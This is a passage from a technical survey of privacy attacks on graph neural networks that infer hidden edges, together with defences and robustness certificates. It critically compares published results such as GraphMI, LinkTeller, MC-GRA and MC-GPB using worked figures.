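The attacker next gives the weighted graph and the features to the model and reads off each node's embedding zᵢ, the list of numbers that the model computes in its second-to-last layer. A graph auto-encoder, an older tool for predicting edges, turns the embeddings into a score for each pair:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ·zⱼ)).

Pairs with similar embeddings get high scores, so the final ranking combines the features, the weights from the search and what the model has learned.

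To produce a graph with whole edges, the attacker draws 20 random graphs, each with the estimated number of edges. The chance of including a pair of nodes is proportional to its score. The attacker keeps the graph with the lowest loss.

As the paper describes it, the scores have little effect on this last step. A GCN's hidden layer ends with a ReLU, so the embeddings contain no negative numbers and every pair scores at least 0.5. No pair can be more than twice as likely as another to be sampled. On Cora, a sample of 5,429 edges would contain at most about 16 real ones on average. The main results depend only on the ranking of the pairs, which does not have this problem.

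### Attacks that only query the model

For the black-box version, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker submits a graph and the model returns only a label for each node. The attacker replaces the cross-entropy with the share of wrong labels and estimates the gradient as

(d/q) Σⱼ uⱼ [L(a + μuⱼ) − L(a − μuⱼ)] / (2μ).

Here L is the attacker's loss, d is the number of pairs, and each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1. The formula measures how the loss changes over a short distance μ forwards and backwards along each direction, then averages over q directions to reduce noise. With q = 100 and 100 steps, the attack uses 10,000 directions. The paper counts these as 10,000 queries, although each direction requires two evaluations of the loss.

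It is unclear how much the queries contribute. On Cora, a direction of length 1 is spread over 3.67 million weights, so with the paper's setting of μ = 0.01, a typical weight changes by only about 0.000005. Such a small change will rarely alter any predicted label, so the share of wrong labels will usually stay the same. The smoothness and sparsity terms do change, but the attacker can calculate them without the model.

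The paper's convergence theorem does not guarantee that the gradient shrinks to zero, because its bound on the gradient contains the term (d + q)/q, which is about 36,650 for Cora and stays above 1 however many queries the attacker makes. In the experiments, the estimated gradient did shrink towards zero.

The second black-box attack, RL-GraphMI, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The program adds one edge at a time, choosing the edge's first node and then its second. The reward is +1 if the model's accuracy on the known labels stays the same or rises, and −1 if it falls. The program stops when the graph has the estimated number of edges.

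### Results

Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random edge above a random pair of nodes with no edge. Random guessing scores 50%. They also tested a baseline, feature similarity, which ranks pairs by the cosine similarity of their features and does not use the model. The table gives the AUC of each method against a GCN. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and the USA and Brazil graphs connect airports linked by direct flights. The nodes in these three graphs have no features.

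| Graph | Feature similarity | GraphMI, white-box | Estimated gradients | RL-GraphMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.3% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Citeseer | 88.9% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Polblogs | | 79.3% | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| USA | | 80.6% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Brazil | | 86.6% | 78.2% | 74.9% |

The white-box attack on Cora took 29 seconds on one graphics processor. Estimating the gradients instead took about 13 minutes. RL-GraphMI needed 270,800 queries and more than an hour and a half to do about as well as feature similarity. On Polblogs it made 1.9 million queries over five hours and did little better than guessing.

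The black-box attacks performed almost as well as GraphMI on the two citation graphs but much worse than it on the graphs without features. This fits the suspicion that the attacks get more information from the features than from the queries.

Without the auto-encoder, the white-box attack's AUC fell to 82.5% on Cora and 70.1% on Polblogs. GraphMI worked better against GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GAT's greater accuracy ties the labels more closely to the edges. With only 20% of Cora's labels, the attack still reached an AUC above 80%, but feature similarity achieves that with no labels.

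Some edges leak much more than others, and the most influential are the easiest to recover. The researchers defined an edge's influence as the drop in the model's accuracy from removing it. Measuring this for every edge would have taken too long, so they found influential edges using attacks that raise a model's error by deleting edges. For the most influential 5% of Cora's edges, GraphMI had an AUC of nearly 100%.

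The paper also tries to prove that edges with more influence are always at greater risk, but the proof has a gap. It takes the attacker's advantage to be p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), where p and q are the model's chances of a correct prediction with and without the edge, and it treats p + q as fixed, although the sum can vary between edges. An edge with p = 1 and q = 0.9 has an influence of 0.1 and gives an advantage of 0.1, while an edge with p = q = 0.5 has no influence but gives an advantage of 0.5. The experiment is better evidence for the claim than the proof.

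### How much of the leak comes from the model

On Citeseer, an attacker who ignored the model and only compared documents' features did slightly better than GraphMI. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Citeseer's rich features, 3,703 per document compared with 1,433 in Cora. But feature similarity is a weak baseline, because it doesn't use the labels that GraphMI's attacker already has.

Labels alone reveal a lot. In Cora, about 81% of edges join documents of the same class, but only about 18% of unconnected pairs share a class. Suppose an attacker ranks all same-class pairs above the others and breaks ties at random. The AUC is then

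0.5 + (0.81 − 0.18)/2 = 0.815.

In *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the same figure, 81.5%, for an attack that used only Cora's labels. They also tested an attack that combined labels with features, again without the model, and repeated the GraphMI attack.

| Graph | Features and labels, no model | GraphMI, original test | GraphMI, repeat test |
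|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.9% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Citeseer | 90.7% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Polblogs (labels only) | 70.5% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| USA (labels only) | 72.8% | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Brazil (labels only) | 61.3% | 86.6% | 68.0% |

The two groups' experiments differed, so the small gap between 84.9% and 86.8% on Cora means little. On the citation graphs, GraphMI's results give no clear evidence that the model leaks anything beyond what the attacker already knew. On the three graphs without features, GraphMI did better than the labels alone in both tests, so some of the information must have come from the model.

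However, a model that withstands a weak attack may still be unsafe. A stronger attack by Zhou and colleagues reached 89.6% on Cora with the same features and labels, so the model leaks some information about that graph too.

Homophily also determines which edges are at risk. In the repeat test on Cora, GraphMI's AUC was 72.4% for edges within a class and 56.9% for edges between classes. Both figures are below the overall 81.2%, so the comparison probably used a harder set of unconnected pairs. On Polblogs, the AUC was 39.1% for links between opposing political camps, which may be the links people most want to hide. An AUC this low means the attack usually ranked a real link below an unconnected pair. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond Homophily* that labels are an unreliable guide to edges in graphs where connected nodes often belong to different classes.

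### False alarms in a sparse graph

The attack's precision is how often the attacker is right when naming two people as friends, which matters to anyone whose friendships could be exposed. An attack can have a high AUC and still have low precision.

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphMI on all the real edges and an equal number of random unconnected pairs. The AUC does not depend on this ratio, which *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (2025) gives as a reason to use the AUC. However, *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) points out that leaving unconnected pairs out of a test removes false alarms and so inflates precision. GraphMI's average precision on Cora, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was 88.3% on the balanced test and would be much lower on the whole graph.

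Cora has 5,429 edges among its 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, or 674 unconnected pairs for every edge. Suppose an attack finds half the edges and wrongly flags 5% of the unconnected pairs.

| | Balanced test | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real edges found | 2,715 | 2,715 |
| False alarms | 271 | about 183,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 1.5% |

The attack distinguishes edges from non-edges equally well in both columns, but on the whole graph more than 98% of the pairs it flags as edges are not edges. Its precision is still about ten times that of random guessing, which, as *LinkTeller* (2021) notes, equals the graph's density (0.15% for Cora). An attacker who knows only the labels and flags every pair in the same class finds 81% of the edges, but with a lower precision of about 0.7%.

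*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports a test on a database of facts about films and other topics, in which about 3% of the candidate pairs had a real link. A simple attack reached an AUC of 95.8% but an average precision of only 43.8%. Real edges are about 20 times rarer in Cora than in that test.

Random unconnected pairs also make the test easier. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) observes that the two nodes in such a pair usually belong to different communities, so a predictor can rule out the pair with little information about friendships within a community. The AUC therefore understates how hard it is for an attacker to find out which members of a group are friends.

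These objections matter less for small, dense graphs. In the Brazil graph, 12% of airport pairs have a flight between them, and the same imaginary attack would have a precision of 58%. Even in Cora, low overall precision does not mean that every edge is safe. An attacker could choose to name only the highest-ranked pairs, and the results for influential edges suggest that some of these would be right. The two GraphMI papers do not report the precision for those pairs.

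Zhang and colleagues also compared the graphs they sampled with the originals. On Cora, an approximate test of whether two graphs have the same shape gave a similarity of 93.7%. The distributions of four statistics, including the number of neighbours per node, matched by 93.2% to 99.9%. But these four statistics don't depend on which node is which. Shuffling the names in a social network would leave all four unchanged, even though nearly all the friendships would be wrong.

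### Private training

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on Cora. The first was differentially private training, which caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise. The table gives the model's accuracy and the AUC of the three attacks.

| Privacy budget | Accuracy | GraphMI | Estimated gradients | RL-GraphMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 80% | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| ε = 10 | 78% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
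| ε = 5 | 65% | 72% | 70% | 65% |
| ε = 1 | 48% | 60% | 61% | 58% |

They conclude that private training cannot both stop the attack and keep the model useful. In 2023 tests by Zhou and colleagues, GraphMI did no better than guessing on Cora after private training, but the model's accuracy fell to 31.5%.

The protection is weaker than the lower rows suggest. Feature similarity has an AUC of 80.3% on Cora without using the model, and no change to the training can prevent it. GraphMI already does worse than that at ε = 5, so a sensible attacker would ignore the model. Lowering ε from 5 to 1 reduces accuracy by another 17 points, and any further weakening of GraphMI doesn't help the owner if the attacker has the features.

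The owner could also train a model without the graph, and that model could not reveal any edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* reported 55.9% accuracy for such a network on Cora. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training nodes, but at ε = 1 the private GCN probably has the drawbacks of using the graph and none of the benefits.

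The stated privacy budgets may not apply to edges, because the usual privacy calculation assumes that each record affects only its own gradient. In a two-layer GCN, one edge can affect the gradients of all the labelled nodes within two steps of either end. A guarantee for edges has to account for all of these gradients.

On the other hand, balanced tests can make a defence look weaker than it is. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), no attack threatened the privately trained models once records from outside the training set outnumbered those in it. Something similar may hold for edges, since unconnected pairs far outnumber connected ones.

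### Changing the graph before training

The second kind of defence hides the real edges by altering the graph before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods:

- Rewiring moves one end of an edge to another node, with a chosen probability for each edge.
- Edge addition inserts false edges between nodes with similar features.
- Edge flipping randomly changes whether each pair of nodes has an edge.

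Edge addition worked best of the three. With GraphMI's AUC lowered to 60%, the model had 64% accuracy under edge addition and 48% under private training. A false neighbour with similar features does little harm to a GCN's averages. Rewiring did poorly, probably because it often connects nodes with different features or labels.

Edge addition does not guarantee privacy, though. Every real edge stays in the training graph, so an attack that recovered this graph accurately would find all of them, mixed with false ones. Inferring edges from feature similarity also works as well as it did without the defence.

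Edge flipping does come with a guarantee. For each pair, the owner keeps the true value with probability 1 − p, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether the pair has an edge. The value therefore changes with probability p/2. Whatever graph comes out, its probability under the two possible true values of a pair differs by a factor of at most

(1 − p/2)/(p/2) = 2/p − 1.

Setting this equal to e^ε gives edge-level differential privacy with ε = ln(2/p − 1). The guarantee covers any model the owner trains on the flipped graph, provided the training does not use the original edges.

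The difficulty is that a sparse graph has so many pairs to flip. The table gives the average result on Cora.

| ε | Chance of flipping a pair | Real edges kept | False edges added | Share of edges that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3,969 (73%) | about 984,000 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 5,393 | about 24,500 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.034% | 5,427 | about 1,200 | 82% |

At ε = 1 the average document goes from 4 neighbours to about 730, of which 3 are real. A GCN that averages over them learns almost nothing from the citations. At ε = 8 most of the real edges remain, so the model should stay accurate, but if an attacker recovered the flipped graph, four in five of its edges would be real.

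The privacy budget ε limits how far the attacker's odds can rise. For a random pair in Cora, the odds of an edge are 1 to 674, and the flipped graph can multiply them by at most e^ε. They can reach about 1 to 248 at ε = 1, and 4.4 to 1 at ε = 8. If the attacker knows the labels, the odds for two documents of the same class start at about 1 to 150, and a budget of ε = 5 can raise them to about even.

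## Defences built for private graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphMI against general privacy methods, which suit graphs poorly. From 2021 on, researchers designed defences specifically for graph models. Some add noise and come with a formal guarantee. Others train the model to hide the graph's edges and are supported only by tests against particular attacks.

### Why ordinary private training fits graphs badly

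Private training caps the length of each gradient at c and adds noise in proportion to the most that changing one record can change the sum of the gradients. In an ordinary dataset this maximum is 2c, because changing one record changes only one gradient.

In a two-layer GCN, a node also affects the gradients of other nodes up to two steps away. If every node has up to 10 neighbours, there are at most 10 + 90 = 100 of these other nodes. If all of them are labelled, changing one node's features can alter 101 gradients and move the total by up to 202c. The same guarantee then needs 101 times as much noise. Deleting the node can affect gradients even farther away, because the weights a GCN gives to neighbours depend on how many neighbours each node has.

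Few real nodes have that much influence, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case. The owner can cap the number of neighbours per node, which removes real edges, or add the noise elsewhere.

### Inferring edges from influence

Private training doesn't stop a second leak. *LinkTeller* describes a company in which one division holds users' friendships and another holds their features and labels. The first division trains a GNN on the combined data. To query it, the second division sends features for a set of users. The first division then runs the GNN on those features and the real friendships, and returns class scores.

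The attack multiplies one user's features by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, and watches everyone else's scores. The influence of user v on user u is

‖P′ᵤ − Pᵤ‖ / Δ,

where Pᵤ and P′ᵤ are u's scores before and after the change. The attacker ranks all pairs by influence and names the top ones as friends, using a guess at the graph's density to decide where to stop. The attacker needs no labels at this stage and knows nothing about the model except that it is a GNN.

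In the earlier example of three nodes in a line, P–Q–R, with features 0, 0 and 6, a one-layer GCN gives R an influence of 2.45 on Q and none on P. With two layers, the influence is 2.04 on Q and 1 on P, so the real edge still ranks first. A node in a k-layer GCN has no influence on nodes more than k steps away, which rules out most pairs in a large graph. The attack cannot detect the edge between P and Q, because it multiplies features and both nodes have features of 0, which stay 0.

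One query per node, plus one for comparison, is enough for LinkTeller. On a graph the size of Cora, that makes 2,709 queries, whereas the query-only version of GraphMI used 10,000 random directions. These figures slightly favour LinkTeller, because its target model applies the secret edges to every query, while GraphMI's attacker has to supply a guessed graph.

The researchers tested the attack on eight datasets where the model classifies nodes it had not seen in training, and on three where it had seen them. In one test, the model learned from friendships among Spanish users of the streaming site Twitch, then classified users in five other networks. The attack recovered many edges and clearly beat random guessing and two earlier methods. In the Twitch test, the friendships at risk were never in the training data, so private training could not have protected them.

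### Noise in the graph

*LinkTeller* therefore tests defences that alter the graph once and use the altered version for both training and queries. The guarantee then covers any number of queries because none of them uses the original edges.

The first defence, EdgeRand, is the random edge flipping that Zhang and colleagues also tried. The false edges it adds hurt accuracy and take up a lot of memory. On the Products graph, it would add about 770 billion false edges at ε = 1.

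LapGraph, the researchers' own method, keeps the graph sparse:

1. Spend a small part of the privacy budget on a noisy count of the edges, T.
2. Add Laplace noise to the entry for every pair of nodes.
3. Keep the T pairs with the highest values as edges and drop the rest.

This solves the memory problem but barely improves accuracy. The table shows the expected result on Cora's 5,429 edges, assuming the count is right and the second step uses nearly the whole budget.

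| ε | Real edges kept by LapGraph | False edges added by LapGraph | False edges added by EdgeRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | about 5,400 | about 984,000 |
| 5 | 980 | about 4,450 | about 24,500 |
| 8 | 4,140 | about 1,290 | about 1,200 |

At ε = 1, LapGraph gives the GCN a graph of normal size, but 99.6% of its edges are false. At ε = 5, LapGraph loses four-fifths of the real edges, while EdgeRand keeps nearly all of them but adds a larger number of false ones. LapGraph makes sense mainly when EdgeRand's graph would not fit in memory.

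Both methods protect against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers proved that if an attacker knows only the graph's density beforehand, the precision of any attack is at most

e^ε × density.

For a graph with a density of 1%, this limit keeps precision below 2% only if ε is at most 0.69. On Cora, the limit is 22% at ε = 5, and above ε = 6.5 it exceeds 100% and so no longer restricts precision. The limit does not hold for an attacker who also knows the labels.

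Consistent with the theory, the two defences did not always stop LinkTeller in experiments with budgets above 5. The researchers hoped that a model might be safe in practice at a larger budget than the theorem requires, and suggested choosing the budget by experiment. But an owner who does that relies on the attack used in the experiment, and gives up some of the guaranteed protection against other attacks.

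They also mention watching for users who repeatedly submit the same nodes with one slightly altered, or limiting the number of queries. Neither comes with a guarantee, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

### Noise in the sums over neighbours

GAP, which Sajadmanesh and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the graph unchanged and adds random noise to the model's computation. A GNN layer sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, a step called aggregation. GAP adds the noise to these sums, a method called aggregation perturbation.

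If every vector has length at most 1, adding an edge changes the sums at its two ends by at most 1 each, so the total change is at most √2. For Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula then gives a standard deviation of about 6.9/ε for every number in every sum. The owner can store the noisy sums and reuse them in each training step without using more of the privacy budget. Each further round of aggregation needs new noise, and splitting the budget equally between two rounds doubles the noise in both.

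Aggregation perturbation is much better suited to a dense social network than to a citation graph, because the noise matters less when a node has many neighbours. The average Cora document has four, so the sum of its neighbours' vectors has length at most 4. At ε = 1, the noise in a vector of 16 numbers has a length of about 27, which hides the information from the citations. For someone with 1,000 friends who have similar features, the sum could have a length close to 1,000, and the same noise would have little effect.

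Protecting a whole node takes more noise than protecting an edge. A node with up to D neighbours contributes to D sums, so removing it can change them by √D in total. With D = 100, that is about seven times the change from one edge. The node's own sum, features and label also enter the later steps of training, so those steps must also be private. Ordinary private training works for them because, once the noisy sums are fixed, each node affects only its own gradient.

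Zhou and colleagues argue in *Beyond Homophily* that GAP and similar methods may protect little against reconstruction at privacy budgets that keep the model useful, and that these methods' guarantees do not directly limit reconstruction. The first point is fair. The second goes too far, because the precision limit in *LinkTeller* follows from edge-level differential privacy alone, though it is too loose to help at large budgets. Zhou and colleagues left GAP out of their comparison because its guarantee concerns nodes, while their tests measure the recovery of edges. GAP could still be tested, since an attacker can rank edges against any model, but how well it resists their attack remains an open question.

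### Matching the model's layers

Zhou and colleagues proposed an attack, MC-GRA, and a paired defence, MC-GPB, in 2023 and extended both in 2026. MC-GRA addresses a weakness in GraphMI, which checks a guessed graph only against the known labels. Many edges don't affect a label but do change the values inside the model. For example, if a model averages a node's feature, 2, with its only neighbour's feature, 3, the result is 2.5. A neighbour with the feature 5 would give 3.5, so the value 2.5 rules it out even if the label would be the same.

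MC-GRA looks for a graph that reproduces such intermediate values. The attacker runs the model on a guessed graph and compares each layer's output with the real one, along with the predictions and labels. The comparison uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence based on whether nodes that are similar in one set of outputs are also similar in the other. A further term pushes each edge's probability towards 0 or 1. The attacker improves the guess by gradient ascent, taking 1,500 steps in the main tests, with random noise added to the guessed edges. Without the noise, the search can settle on a graph that matches the outputs only because the features already account for most of those outputs.

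This attacker needs the model's parameters, and can use the layers' outputs only if somebody has released them. Some companies pass these outputs to other services, for example to recommend similar items. Each step of the attack compares all pairs of nodes, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of nodes.

Access to the hidden layers helps most when the attacker has little other information. On Cora, MC-GRA reached an AUC of 89.6% with only features and labels, and adding the hidden layers raised it to 90.5%. On the USA airport graph, which has no features, adding them raised the AUC from 82.5% to 87.8%.

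Another of their tests shows that these scores can depend little on the model. A six-layer GraphSAGE, another kind of GNN, classified only 14.5% of Cora's documents correctly, about the same as random guessing among seven classes. The attack still had an AUC of 84% against it when using features and labels. Combining features and labels without any model does about as well, and reached 89.2% in one set of their experiments. Differences of a few points on Cora are therefore weak evidence of how much a model leaks.

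### When joined nodes differ

*Beyond Homophily* adds three graphs of university web pages (Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin), in which 81% to 91% of links join pages of different classes. Ranking pairs of nodes by whether their labels agree gives an AUC of 34.7% on Texas, well below the 50% of random guessing. The extended attack, MC-GRA+, adds a term that favours edges between nodes with different predicted classes. The term's usefulness depends on the accuracy of those predictions, and a GCN often predicts badly on graphs like these.

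Zhou and colleagues highlight an improvement of more than 100% on Cornell, where their new attack raised the AUC from 32.8% for a simple average of similarity scores to 67.4%. But an attacker could get 67.2% by reversing the simple ranking so that the least similar pairs come first, so nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing which order to use. On Texas, the new attack reached 72.1%, well above the simple average in either order (45.5%, or 54.5% when reversed).

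### Training a model to hide its edges

MC-GPB changes the model's training so that the layers reveal less about the adjacency matrix. From each layer's output Hₗ it computes a score for every pair of nodes, Sₗ = σ(HₗHₗᵀ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Similar nodes get high scores. Training then minimises

classification loss + β Σₗ CKA(Sₗ, A) + β′ Σₗ CKA(Hₗ, Hₗ₊₁).

CKA is a version of HSIC that ignores the overall scale of the outputs, which can change a lot during training. The first penalty discourages scores that match the real edges. The second discourages each layer from passing on details that the next layer doesn't need. At every step, the method also deletes random edges before running the model. MC-GPB+ adds a penalty for edges between classes.

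The penalties pull against the classification task. Under homophily, a good classifier gives similar outputs to nodes of the same class, and those are the nodes most likely to be joined. Zhou and colleagues prove that some leakage is unavoidable. If the layers H keep everything the edges A tell us about the labels Y beyond the features X, then

I(A; H | X) ≥ I(A; Y | X),

where I measures shared information, given the features. A model cannot benefit from the edges and contain no trace of them. In a simplified random graph, they also find a lower limit on the leakage that depends on the square of the gap between the edge probabilities within and between classes. The limit is the same whether joined nodes tend to be alike or different.

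They tested the protected models against attackers with seven different combinations of knowledge. The table gives a GCN's accuracy and the highest attack AUC among the seven, since an attacker who has all the information can choose to use only part of it.

| Graph | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected | Best AUC, unprotected | Best AUC, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76% | 73% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
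| Citeseer | 63% | 60% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Polblogs | 84% | 83% | 85.3% | 79.1% |
| USA | 47% | 39% | 91.3% | 85.3% |
| Brazil | 77% | 81% | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Texas | 62% | 71% | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Cornell | 47% | 69% | 69.9% | 57.5% |
| Wisconsin | 57% | 58% | 83.5% | 83.0% |

The paper describes the attack on the Texas graph as close to chance, with an AUC of 55%. That figure is for an attacker who uses the features and labels. One who uses the features and predictions still gets 72.4%, but would have to work out which combination is best, perhaps by practising on a public graph of the same kind. Even so, the defence gives modest protection on most of these graphs. The model loses little accuracy in most cases, and on Cornell it becomes much more accurate, probably because a GCN does better there when it relies less on neighbouring nodes.

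The defence is sensitive to how it measures similarity. When the researchers replaced CKA with a plain dot product on Cora, the AUC obtained by comparing the layers' outputs fell from 70.1% to 47.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 30.6%. Without the random deletion of edges, accuracy on the Brazil graph dropped from 81% to 54%.

Each training step requires the usual computation plus an amount that grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of nodes. Each table of pair scores is as big as the full adjacency matrix, so the method in this form cannot protect large graphs such as Products.

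### The missing adaptive test

MC-GPB has no formal guarantee, and Zhou and colleagues say they did not test it against an adaptive attack. They suggest that an attacker could average over the random edge deletions, or train a separate model to predict edges from the layers' outputs, and that model might pick up patterns the similarity penalty misses.

The paper's figures suggest a simpler adaptive attack. On Texas, comparing the hidden layers' outputs gave an AUC of 35.3% without protection and 15.6% with it, which the paper reports as a 56% reduction. But an AUC of 15.6% means that real edges usually rank below unconnected pairs. The protected model therefore reveals more to an attacker who reverses the ranking, giving an AUC of 84.4% compared with 64.7% for the unprotected model.

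The same thing happened with GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give a node's neighbours. The defence lowered the AUC on Texas from 75.7% to 11.9%, but an attacker who reverses the ranking gets 88.1%. The attacker has to know to reverse it, but could learn this from a similar graph. The corresponding AUC for the protected GCNs was also below 50% on Cornell and Wisconsin. A privacy defence should bring the AUC close to 50%, because pushing it further down leaks information again.

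In the paper's comparison at similar accuracy, MC-GPB balanced privacy and accuracy much better than private training or random noise did. But private training also limits attacks that the comparison did not include, provided its privacy budget accounts properly for the edges, while MC-GPB's results apply only to the attacks the researchers ran.

### Graphs with several kinds of node

All of these defences treat every node and edge alike. In a heterogeneous graph, nodes and edges come in several types, and the nodes might be authors, papers and research teams. In *Model Inversion Attacks on Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) presented HeteGMI, which they describe as the first inversion attack on models of such graphs.

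Attacks like GraphMI assume that joined nodes have similar features, but an author and a paper may have no features in common to compare. HeteGMI instead compares nodes of the same type that are linked through another type. If B is the table of which author wrote which paper, then BBᵀ counts the papers that each pair of authors wrote together. The attack penalises a guessed graph in which co-authors have very different features. As in GraphMI, it also minimises the model's error on the known labels and keeps each edge weight between 0 and 1.

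A second penalty expects each node to resemble its neighbours taken together. In the version for ordinary graphs, the penalty is

‖xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the neighbours of node i. Because it uses a sum and not an average, it can count against the true graph. A node with the feature 1 and one identical neighbour has a penalty of 0, but with four identical neighbours the penalty is 9.

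Liu and colleagues found that attacks designed for ordinary graphs did not work on heterogeneous models, but HeteGMI did. In HeteGMI, the attacker can read the model's scores but not its parameters. However, the update rule uses the gradient of the loss, which such an attacker would have to estimate from many queries. Neither MC-GPB nor the two defences in *LinkTeller* were tested on heterogeneous graphs. Edge flipping would keep its guarantee on these graphs, but MC-GPB's penalty would have to change because it scores pairs of nodes by their similarity.

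### Combining defences

An owner who worries about both theft and sabotage will want several defences at once. Сазонов, Лукьянов and Мелешин (2024), in *Дилемма защитника* ("The Defender's Dilemma"), tested whether defences against poisoning and evasion work together, but did not include any privacy defence.

The experiments used two kinds of GNN on Cora and Photo, a graph of 7,650 products that people buy together. The defence against poisoning was Jaccard filtering, and the defence against evasion was either adversarial training or a penalty on large gradients. Each defence helped against its own kind of attack, and combining them did little harm on clean data. Under attack, however, the combination did worse than the matching defence alone. When both attacks happened together, accuracy fell further in three of the four pairings of model and graph.

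The paper offers a theorem to explain this. In adversarial training, the model is trained on graphs in which an attacker has changed some percentage of the edges. If the filter has already deleted part of the graph, the same percentage allows fewer changes. On Cora, 5% of the edges is 271. If a filter removed a fifth of Cora's edges, training would include only 217 changes, while the real attacker could still make 271. Under the paper's assumptions, the correlation between the changes in edge count in training and in the real attack is √(1 − m), where m is the share of edges deleted, which gives 0.89 in this example.

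A mismatch this small seems unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy, and the owner can correct it by allowing more changes in training, as Sazonov and colleagues suggest. The theorem also covers only changes to edges, not features. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they are limited. The researchers chose all settings on Cora and reused them on Photo, and they dropped Metattack because they could not reproduce its published results. Training one model under the poisoning attack took up to 10 hours, so they averaged those results over five runs instead of the usual fifteen.

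Privacy defences may be easier to combine with a filter than with adversarial training. If the features are public, an owner can flip edges at random and then apply Jaccard filtering. The privacy guarantee still holds because the filter uses only the noisy graph and the public features. The filter would also delete any false edge between documents that share no words. If the owner filtered first, the guarantee would need a new proof, because the filter would act on the private graph. In adversarial training, if the model trains on the original graph, it can learn the edges that the noise was supposed to hide.

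## Provable guarantees and their computing cost

An attack that lowers a model's accuracy to 60% shows that the worst case is 60% or lower. If a certificate proves that no attack within the same budget can push accuracy below 45%, the worst case lies between 45% and 60%. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes attacks as upper bounds on robustness and certificates as lower bounds. Adaptive attacks broke several graph defences that had passed weaker tests, but even a fully informed attacker can't beat a correct proof while staying within the proof's budget and assumptions. Most certificates cover only one kind of change, and many take far more computation than the model itself.

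### Voting over random graphs

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) applied randomised smoothing to GNNs. The defender makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with one probability and adding each missing edge with another. The model classifies the node in every copy, and the majority vote decides its class. A few edits by an attacker change the mix of random copies only slightly, so they can change only a limited share of the votes.

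Suppose the random copies of a graph lose each edge with probability 0.4 and gain none, and 99% of the classifier's votes on them are correct. The attacker then deletes one edge. That edge was already missing from 40% of the original graph's copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the wrong votes (1% of the total) came from those copies, so at most 1/40, or 2.5%, of the votes on the attacked graph are wrong.

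| Edges the attacker deletes | Original copies that lack all of them | Most wrong votes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.56% | 39% |
| 5 | 1.02% | 98% |

The certificate therefore covers four deletions. False edges are harder to cover because one added by the attacker survives in 60% of the copies, and the votes from all of those could be wrong. Deleting 90% of edges at random would give a guarantee against six false edges, but each copy would keep only a tenth of the graph's edges.

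Adding random edges can also help, but in a sparse graph the false edges soon outnumber the real ones. Earlier methods flipped every entry with the same probability. At 1%, this would give each node in Cora-ML about 28 false neighbours, compared with an average of 6 real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore chose separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges. In one test they deleted 40% of edges but added each missing edge with a probability of 0.00002, which produced about 90 false edges in a graph of 2,995 nodes.

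The same method can also protect node features. With a flip probability of 10% for both deletion and addition, a GCN's predictions were safe on average against about two deleted features or two added features. With probabilities of 60% for deletion and 1% for addition, the averages rose to 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions.

Guarantees for edges were weaker, especially against added edges, and Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust. But a guarantee against deletions can also help when an attacker has already added edges. If the guarantee covers up to four deletions and the attacker added no more than four edges, deleting those edges recovers the clean graph, so the vote would have been the same there. This assumes that the model has not changed, because the certificate covers evasion but not poisoning.

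The calculation also used to take a lot of computing. An earlier method sorted the possible random graphs into groups, and the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues found a way to use only one more group than the number of edits, whatever the size of the graph.

Most of the remaining computing time goes to running the model, which they did a million times per certification. They needed that many runs because the defender can only estimate the true share of votes from a sample. After 1,000 unanimous votes, the defender can be 99% confident that the true share is at least 99.54%, which is enough for five deletions in the example above. A million unanimous votes are enough for 12. A GNN classifies every node in one run, so the same million runs serve the whole graph. At 5 milliseconds each, they take about 1.4 hours.

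These random changes resemble the edge flipping that protects private graphs but do not provide comparable privacy because averaging over a million copies cancels most of the noise.

### A very wide graph model is an SVM

To rule out poisoning, a defender has to know how every change the attacker could make would affect training. The optimality conditions of an SVM describe this effect, but an ordinary GNN has no equally convenient conditions. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem for GNNs with infinitely wide hidden layers.

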